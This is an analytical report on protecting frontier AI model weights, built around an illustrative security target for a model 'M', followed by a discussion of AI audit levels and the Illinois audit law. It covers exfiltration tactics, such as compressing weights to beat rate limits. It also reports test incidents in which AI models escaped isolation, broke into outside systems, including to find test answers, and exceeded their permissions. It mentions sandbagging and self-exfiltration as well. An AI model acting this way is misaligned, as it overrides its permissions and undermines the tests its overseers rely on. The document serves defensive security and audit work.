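An attacker who has a malware classifier's weights can fool the classifier more easily. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, are worth stealing for their own sake, because whoever has a copy can run the model without having paid to train it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that a thief could also strip out the safeguards that the developer built into the weights.

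Some developers already claim to prevent such theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes one developer's promise to make stealing its weights "extremely difficult" for attackers who don't work for a state, and "eventually" for those who do as well. The policy scored zero for quantitative containment thresholds because it had none. A security target would have to be more exact, because a laboratory couldn't test a promise that doesn't define "extremely difficult" or give a date for "eventually".

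### An illustrative target

The target below is an illustration, and no developer, laboratory or scheme has issued it. Its claim is that for one year no attacker in a defined class can copy the weights of a model called M. The class consists of criminal groups of up to ten experienced people with six months to carry out an attack, and individual employees who act alone or for such a group.

The asset is M's weights, which take up 2 terabytes. The asset also includes backups, versions saved during training, compressed versions, and the keys that decrypt any of them. If the developer listed only the finished weights, the security claim could still be true after someone stole a backup.

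| Place | Inside the boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted disks and the device that holds the keys | The building |
| Inference servers, which run M for its users | The servers and their software | The data centre's owner and guards |
| Training cluster | The machines and the researchers' tools | The chip manufacturer |
| Staff access | The system that grants and records permissions | The staff |

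This boundary includes machines that the developer may not own. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights during inference, training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while inference has to spread across rented chips and shared data centres. Weights can also end up in places the table doesn't list. *Security*, a presentation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that researchers sometimes still keep them on their laptops.

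The developer lists three threats:

- T.INTRUDER: a criminal group takes control of an inference server over the internet and copies the weights.
- T.INSIDER: an employee, or an AI agent working with an employee's permissions, copies the weights from the training cluster.
- T.STRAY: an attacker finds a copy that the developer has forgotten.

It also makes three assumptions:

- A.SITE: intruders can't enter the data centres or open the machines.
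- A.PAIR: no two of the people who approve exports of the weights conspire.
- A.SIZE: the data that must leave the servers each day is far smaller than the weights.

Each assumption needs an objective for the environment. For example, the owners of the data centres must guard them, and the developer must vet the people who approve exports. The table shows the objectives for the developer's own systems, with one requirement for each.

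| Objective | Threats | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| O.SEALED: the weights are unreadable outside approved machines | T.INTRUDER, T.STRAY | The key device gives a key only to a machine that proves it runs approved software | Evaluators alter a machine's software and ask for the key |
| O.TWO: nobody can export the weights alone | T.INSIDER | Every export needs two approvals | Evaluators log in as a researcher, then as an administrator, and try to export alone |
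| O.SLOW: the weights can leave only slowly, even if other protections fail | T.INTRUDER, T.INSIDER | At most 5 gigabytes a day leave the servers | Evaluators study the hardware, try to exceed the limit and look for other routes out |
| O.LIST: the developer knows where every copy is | T.STRAY | A register lists every copy | Evaluators hide marked copies, some on laptops, and see whether the developer's searches find them |

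The catalogue of functional requirements covers part of this. Its component for resource quotas, FRU_RSA.1, could express the daily limit, and the access control components could express the two-approval rule. The register would probably need an extended component, because it concerns how a company keeps its records rather than how a product behaves.

The developer could compare its list of threats with a published one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to attack weights, in nine categories. The comparison shows that the target for M omits tampered hardware, extortion and armed break-ins. It also omits distillation, in which someone trains a new model on M's answers. A reader might think the claim that the weights "cannot be copied" covers distillation. RAND's researchers assume there are methods they don't know about, so matching their list wouldn't prove that nothing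 is missing, but the comparison would oblige the developer to explain each omission.

### How compression weakens the daily limit

At 5 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 400 days to remove 2 terabytes, which is longer than the year in the claim. But the thief might not need to remove that much. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes shrinking language models to less than a sixteenth of their size, with little loss of quality, by dropping the usual requirement that a compressed model still run efficiently. A thief doesn't need to meet that requirement because the weights can be decompressed later.

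If M's weights are compressed by a factor of sixteen, they take up 125 gigabytes, and an attacker could extract them in 25 days. To restore the 400 days, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 0.3 gigabytes a day. At four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), M's output would fall from 1.25 billion tokens a day to about 78 million. The developer would have to either drop the claim or stop serving most of its customers.

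The thief has to compress the weights on the machines that hold them, and allowing only approved software on those machines should prevent this. But developers compress their own models to make them cheaper to run, so a dishonest researcher might have a legitimate reason to use a compression program.

A limit of this kind is also weaker than it looks, because stolen weights don't expire. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's methodology treats an attack as unexploitable if it takes longer than the asset stays useful, as when a key changes every week and the attack takes two weeks. But the developer can't change stolen weights, so a thief who has taken half of them keeps that half. The limit therefore helps only if the developer notices the theft or M becomes obsolete before the thief finishes. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits were very effective and compatible with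 normal use, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to normal use.

### An organisation instead of a boxed product

A laboratory can test a gateway on its own bench, but it would have to examine M's protections where they are in use. Common Criteria evaluators have some experience of this, because from EAL3 they check security at the vendor's development site. In the methodology's sample checklist for such a visit, the evaluators ask whether the fence is high enough and find an emergency exit that the vendor's documents don't mention. The visit is a small part of a gateway evaluation and supports confidence in the product, but for M the evaluators would mostly be examining the site and the people who work there.

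Insiders are the second difficulty. The network device profile assumes that administrators are trustworthy. M's developer can't assume this, because RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk to weights. The developer still has to assume something about people, but its assumption, A.PAIR, is much weaker because it allows any one person to be dishonest.

Evaluators can't determine whether an administrator is honest, but this lets them test whether a dishonest one could succeed alone. The test would have to cover the people who maintain the protections. If one engineer can raise the daily limit, for instance, O.SLOW fails even if the limit itself works. Reducing the number of people with access would make this easier to check. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number in the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or infeasible.

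The boundary also keeps changing. In a single week, the developer might rent servers in another data centre, save a new version of M and give a contractor access to the training cluster. Each change could put weights somewhere that no evaluator has examined.

The developer could reduce this problem by having the laboratory evaluate the rule for admitting machines instead of a list of machines. Only servers that proved they were running the approved software would receive the keys, so the developer could add or remove rented servers without a new evaluation. But researchers change their software all the time, and somebody has to decide which changes need a new evaluation. The rule also doesn't work for people, because a new contractor can't prove anything comparable.

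### Parts that a laboratory could evaluate as products

Some of M's protections are products with a stable boundary. One is the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. A laboratory could evaluate it much as it evaluates a smart card chip, and the certificate would support the claim that an attacker can't extract the keys. The certificate would not cover who may ask the module to decrypt the weights, or what happens to the weights once they are decrypted.

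RAND recommended developing similar devices with an interface designed for machine learning. If the weights stayed inside such a device and only M's answers left it, a certificate could cover much more of the claim. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still describes such hardware in terms of what it could do.

Another candidate is confidential computing hardware, which hides data in use from the computer's owner and from other software on the machine. It can also produce attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. M's developer needs both on rented servers. RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard, report several remaining gaps:

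- Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.
- On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the isolation of memory and the checking of code depend on the computer's main processor, so the AI chip can't protect the weights by itself.
- Current products don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

A certificate for such a chip would therefore probably depend on an assumption like A.SITE. M's developer would have to pass that assumption on to the owner of the rented data centre, whose technicians can open the machines.

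Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of chips before accepting them. The tests should show that the host computer can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These are ordinary functional tests. If buyers agreed on a protection profile for AI chips, one laboratory could run them for every buyer.

Certifying each part separately wouldn't certify the whole system. According to the methodology, flaws that are hard to exploit one at a time may be easier to exploit together. An attacker may also avoid the certified parts. For example, if an unencrypted backup is missing from the register, a thief can take it without attacking the security module or the chips.

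### Attacker levels and assurance levels

RAND's researchers defined five security levels by the attacker that a system should resist. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
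| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

To assign the measures to levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts about how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each class of attacker. RAND generally put each measure in the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it prevents. Eight of the attacks were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

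The claim for M roughly corresponds to SL3. An evaluation assurance level would also show how closely someone had examined that claim. A developer could announce SL5 after an afternoon of internal review. Another could have a laboratory read all its source code and confirm only that amateurs can't steal the weights. A government that relies on either claim needs to know which attackers it covers and how closely it was examined.

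RAND's measures include more demanding tests at higher levels. SL3 calls for an elite outside team with access to the design and code, and SL4 calls for repeated attempts to extract the weights. But RAND did not write rules for deciding whether a developer has reached a level, and said its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Without an independent examination, a developer's stated level is a self-assessment. The experts also disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

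The vulnerability components of Common Criteria include a scale of attacker strength, but it stops too low to cover state attackers. Even the highest component, AVA_VAN.5, requires a product to resist only attacks that score up to 24 points. An attack that takes experts in several fields more than six months scores 27 (19 for time and 8 for expertise), even if they use only public information and ordinary equipment and have unlimited access to the product. A product could therefore pass at AVA_VAN.5 even if the evaluators knew of this attack.

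The points for time can also be misleading when the attacker is a state. They include the time needed to discover a flaw, but an intelligence agency may have discovered it years ago for use against another target. RAND similarly notes that the cost of developing an attack from scratch is a poor guide to what the attack costs an agency that already has the tools.

No one can check the levels against a record of thefts either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had counted at least one leak of a leading model. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew about never became public, so the lack of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe.

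### Work on the top level since 2024

In 2024 RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national effort to reach that level.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes from a non-profit task force founded in March 2025, which includes engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The first version, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

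Under the draft, the weights are in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to be carried by hand on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. They also state the A.SIZE assumption mentioned above, and require other controls if the model is not much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

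The draft resembles a protection profile in that it builds on a catalogue whose entries, like those in Common Criteria, contain blanks to fill in and lists to choose from. The catalogue is NIST SP 800-53, an American set of security controls for organisations. It was a better starting point than Common Criteria because it has controls for hiring, guards and suppliers. The draft's part on design documents mentions Common Criteria, because NIST's text refers readers to it there.

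Some of the hardest questions remain open. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement. They regard an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to this threat for later versions.

A target that covers only the weights also leaves out what the staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-level approach to research ideas, such as a better training method, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Someone can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation, which a daily limit on data wouldn't stop. The draft standard counts research among the assets to protect, but the target for M doesn't, even though a competitor who learned how to train M might not need its weights.

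### Test environments that were not isolated

Developers test how well their models can attack computers, and try to do so in environments with no route to real systems. M's developer might list this isolation as an assumption, A.TEST, and evaluators would then not check it. In 2026 two developers disclosed that such an assumption had been false.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, a model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, the company's models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

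Anthropic's prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic found it only when it searched its records in July.

The two failures call for different checks. A short program that tried to reach an outside address before each test would probably have revealed Anthropic's open connection. It might well have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, where the models got through an existing barrier. To find such a weakness in advance, evaluators have to attack the barrier with at least the skill of the model it will contain. But developers run these tests because they don't yet know how skilled the model is, so they should build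 the barrier for a more capable attacker than they expect.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a third incident, in which the company's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so isolation didn't fail, but the model broke the assumption that it would stay within its permissions. That assumption is much like assuming that an administrator is honest. In this test and in Anthropic's own, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often the versions that customers use would behave this way.

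These were break-ins at other organisations, not thefts of the developers' weights. A model's weights are normally on inference servers, and the test environment receives only the commands the model issues. The incidents still matter for M because T.INSIDER includes AI agents that work with an employee's permissions. The developer should make isolation an objective for its own systems, so that the laboratory has to test it. If a partner runs the test environment, either the boundary must include the partner's machines or the partner must supply evidence about them.

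### How AI changes the score of an attack

Under the methodology, a security target's author chooses a vulnerability component by scoring every attack that must not succeed, taking the highest total and picking a component that requires at least that much resistance. AI can lower these totals.

Suppose the program that receives users' requests for M contains an unknown flaw that could let an attacker take control of an inference server. The program is open source, and anyone can send requests to M. The table shows the attack's scores under three conditions, using the points for attack potential given earlier. The times and skills are invented.

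| Factor | Expert without AI | Attacker with a restricted AI model | Attacker after such a model becomes freely available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months: 10 | A week: 1 | A week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 | Standard: 0 |
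| Total | 16 (Moderate) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) | 4 (Basic) |

The server would pass at AVA_VAN.3 despite the flaw if attackers had no AI, but only at AVA_VAN.2 if they had a restricted model. Once anyone could obtain such a model, the server would fail every vulnerability component, even though its software had not changed.

The points for equipment make a large difference. The methodology counts equipment as bespoke if its distribution is controlled or if it is very expensive. A capable model without cyber safeguards that only a few organisations can use seems to qualify. Its 7 points no longer apply once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Even before then, a restricted model may be everyday equipment for an employee of M's developer, so the last column may already describe the insider.

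There is good reason to expect scores to fall, but little basis for saying by how much. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that models can break into real systems, and Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. However, the six runs out of 141,006 aren't a success rate, because the models were not supposed to attack real organisations. The figure also doesn't show how much time or skill a person would have needed to direct such an attack. Testers could set the points properly by having people of different skill levels attack the same simulated network with and without a model, and recording how long each person took.

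Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws. If M's developer finds the flaw first and repairs it, the attack no longer works and so gets no score. This favours developers who can search their software and install repairs quickly. It also makes slow certification more harmful, because each week of delay gives attackers more time to find the flaw too.

M's security target should therefore state which AI models the evaluators assumed an attacker could use, and on what date. The laboratory would have to rescore the known attacks whenever a much more capable model became available. It would also need to keep a record of the attacks that M's systems had passed by only a few points, because these would be the first to become practical.

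## Assurance levels, auditors and mandates for frontier AI developers

The security target for M covers only the theft of its weights. Customers and governments also want to know whether M could help someone build a weapon, whether its safeguards work, and whether its developer follows its own published safety rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check such claims using confidential information, and that every audit state how much confidence it justifies. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which could gain business from the proposal.

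### Four levels of audit

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are rough, and the dates for the top two levels depend on large investments starting soon.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Resistance to deception | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of one system, some internal information | Takes the developer's statements largely on trust | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
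| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Can find carelessness and selective reporting | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, any system or decision | Can find most concealment | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Can find even fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

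Suppose a developer claims that its model can't reliably help anyone carry out new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-1, the auditor might question the model for three weeks and report finding no evidence against the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat a sample of the developer's tests and check that customers are using the model the auditor tested. At AAL-3, the auditor would track the developer's use of computing power to find out whether it had secretly trained a more dangerous model.

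At AAL-4, the auditor considers that the developer may have forged those records. Separate teams with no shared tools would check the claim, cut open sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need this much assurance. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

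Brundage and colleagues took the distinction between limited and reasonable assurance from financial auditing, and the idea of very high assurance from arms control. Their assurance levels resemble the evaluation assurance levels in Common Criteria but do not seem to derive from them. Their review of other fields has sections on food, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing, but none on Common Criteria.

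### Whether people would misread these levels too

Both scales grade how closely the evaluator has looked, not how safe the product or company is. A Common Criteria evaluation stays inside the boundary set in the security target at every level, whereas an AI audit has to cover more of the company as its level rises. Brundage and colleagues designed the AI levels this way because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company. For example, the public version of M might have good safeguards while researchers use an internal version that has none. Tying scope to the level is an improvement, since buyers of the Ivanti gateway had to discover for themselves that the evaluation left out its tunnels. Unlike evaluation assurance levels, the AI levels also grade how far the auditor distrusts the developer.

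The public would still learn less from an AAL alone than from an EAL. A product with an EAL4 certificate has at least met the claims in its security target, but AAL-3 auditors could conclude with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. That developer could still announce that it had "completed an AAL-3 audit", and many readers would take this as praise. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, exclusions, level and conclusions. That would help careful readers, but Microsoft's security target for Windows 2000 was public too, and its press release still led with the level.

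The new levels also bundle several things together, including the auditor's access and the length of the audit. If an auditor had full access to M's weights but only for three weeks, the access would fit AAL-3 and the duration AAL-1. People would probably add a plus sign to the level in such cases, as they do with EAL4+ in Common Criteria.

### What an evaluator needs to see

An auditor usually accesses the model through the developer's servers, so the developer controls what the auditor sees. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what evaluators need into access to the model, information about it, and time.

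With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets them study all of its internals and retrain it.

Suppose M gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. Evaluators who ask 1,000 times have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000). If they can see the probabilities, they can calculate how likely M is to write that answer without waiting for it to appear. They may also need a version of M without its safeguards, because when the ordinary version refuses to answer, they can't easily tell whether M lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it.

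Information useful to outside evaluators includes the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. The time they have to evaluate a model before its release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might be enough for a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is much more capable than its predecessor. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for instance when the decision to release a model depends on the results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Charnock and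 colleagues interpret the three standards the code mentions as corresponding to their levels.

The evidence differs from what a Common Criteria laboratory receives.

| Subject | Common Criteria laboratory | Auditor of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| How the product works | Interface descriptions, design documents, source code from EAL4 | The model's answers and internals, since its code reveals little about its behaviour |
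| How the company works | Development procedures, with site security from EAL3 | Decision records, incident reports, staff interviews |
| Where testing happens | Usually the laboratory | Usually the developer's servers |
| What was tested | A numbered version | A service that the developer can change during the test |

The last difference has already caused problems. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have switched to weaker model versions without notice when their servers were overloaded, and that updates during an evaluation have invalidated earlier results. Developers also often decline to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, so a model might do better in the next evaluation only because it was trained on them.

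Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI that drew on 39 experts, identified seven kinds of risk. Some involve deliberate attacks, such as stealing the model, tampering with it or misusing an evaluator's password. Others can result from carelessness, such as leaving an evaluator's access open after the work ends. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

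Hurel and colleagues separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them. This would help M's developer, whose security target must count auditors as possible insiders. An auditor who only needs to observe M's internal activity shouldn't be able to alter its weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that deactivate automatically, document rooms on the developer's premises, and interfaces that let evaluators use some white-box methods without receiving the weights.

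### The Illinois audit law

Purchasing rules created most of the demand for Common Criteria evaluations. Brundage and colleagues recommend such rules for AI audits too, but the firmest demand so far comes from an Illinois law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028.

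The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists subjects the framework must address, including thresholds for catastrophic risk and the protection of model weights. But before Illinois acted, Brundage and colleagues observed that such laws generally require developers to have safety policies and set few standards for what the policies must achieve. A developer could easily comply with a vague framework, just as a vendor can pass a Common Criteria evaluation more easily by claiming less.

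The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. This rule excludes an auditor who owns shares in the developer but not one who fears losing it as a client, which was the problem with Common Criteria laboratories.

Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent. According to National Law Review, the law will probably cover only a handful of developers, so a specialist auditor would also need other kinds of client.

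The full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the public gets a redacted version. Common Criteria similarly divides its reports between the scheme and the public.

A developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified model, but the audits are annual, so a model released just after one could be in use for most of a year before the next. Brundage and colleagues want major releases and serious incidents to trigger reviews, and automatic monitoring to detect smaller changes. Under their proposal, an audit's conclusions would lapse when the assumptions behind them were no longer true.

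The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer at the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, about the price of one AAL-2 audit. The bad publicity from a violation would probably cost the developer more than the fine.

Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of startups, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). The revenue threshold largely addresses this objection. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

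A shortage of auditors is a more serious concern. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organizations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety employ only a few hundred people full-time. Accounting firms could add staff quickly, but most would have to learn to test models.

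### Other sources of demand

Congress could still weaken or replace the Illinois requirement. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes the revised version more likely, though someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

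**California.** Of two bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state. A register would at least let the public identify an auditor they wanted to complain about, which the researchers who broke the Ingenico terminal could not do. In July 2026 Latham & Watkins found no equivalent to the Illinois audit in California law.

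**The European Union.** Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can require the developer to provide access. Unlike in Illinois, the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. How often the Commission carries out these evaluations will depend on how many skilled people it can hire. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

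Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must also arrange independent evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. The developers report to the regulator in private. The code has criteria for deciding whether a new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, a judgement much like the one a Common Criteria scheme makes about a patched product. Signing is voluntary, and as of January 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

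On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

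Embedded evaluators could notice changes as they happen instead of waiting for an annual audit. But people who work inside a company can be pressured by it. Brundage and colleagues describe how the American aviation regulator let Boeing employees represent it in certifying the 737 MAX. In internal surveys, 39 per cent reported undue pressure from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Embedded evaluators should be better protected because they would have a different employer, but a company that admits them voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

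### Whether to fix the criteria now

Illinois will require audits before anyone has agreed what auditors should look for. During the debate on the bill, Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. TechNet used this as an argument against mandatory audits, but it is also an argument for writing a catalogue of requirements before 2028. Without one, each auditor will have to invent criteria, and developers can look for the auditor whose criteria are easiest to meet. A shared catalogue would also help new auditors learn faster.

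Hurel and colleagues likewise want evaluators and developers to agree on common terms and levels of access. Recent proposals classify fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, in different ways. Charnock and colleagues include it in white-box access. Hurel and colleagues adopted Charnock and colleagues' three levels but list fine-tuning under grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning in a category separate from both. A contract for "grey-box access" could therefore leave the developer and auditor arguing about whether the auditor may fine-tune M, which is one of the best ways to discover what it can do.

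The main argument against fixing criteria early is that evaluation methods are immature. Evaluators disagree about which capabilities count as dangerous and score them differently. If a standard specified a list of questions about dangerous capabilities and a pass mark, a model that recognised the test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, would pass. Developers could also train their models to pass without making them safer. Standards take years to revise, while a model's capabilities can change within months. Common Criteria went about five years without a revision before its 2022 edition, and its evaluators were mostly testing familiar kinds of product.

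Brundage and colleagues want standard procedures and reports, but warn that standardisation "should not lock in immature practices". They propose fixing the goals of an audit and letting auditors choose and change the methods, under the supervision of a body that can inspect their work and revoke their accreditation. That body would need to use its powers more readily than Common Criteria schemes seem to have done, because a lax auditor could otherwise choose easy methods.

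The two sides are partly talking about different things. Definitions of access, conflict-of-interest rules and report contents depend very little on what the next model can do, so there is little reason to delay agreeing on them. Lists of dangerous capabilities and pass marks depend on it heavily. The assurance levels fall in between. Auditors have already piloted AAL-1, but a law requiring AAL-4 would rely on methods that nobody has shown to work on a whole company.

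Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Such an experiment could help decide when a test is ready to be included in a standard. If two competent teams ran the same test on a model and disagreed about whether it was dangerous, including the test in a standard would make their reports look comparable when they weren't.
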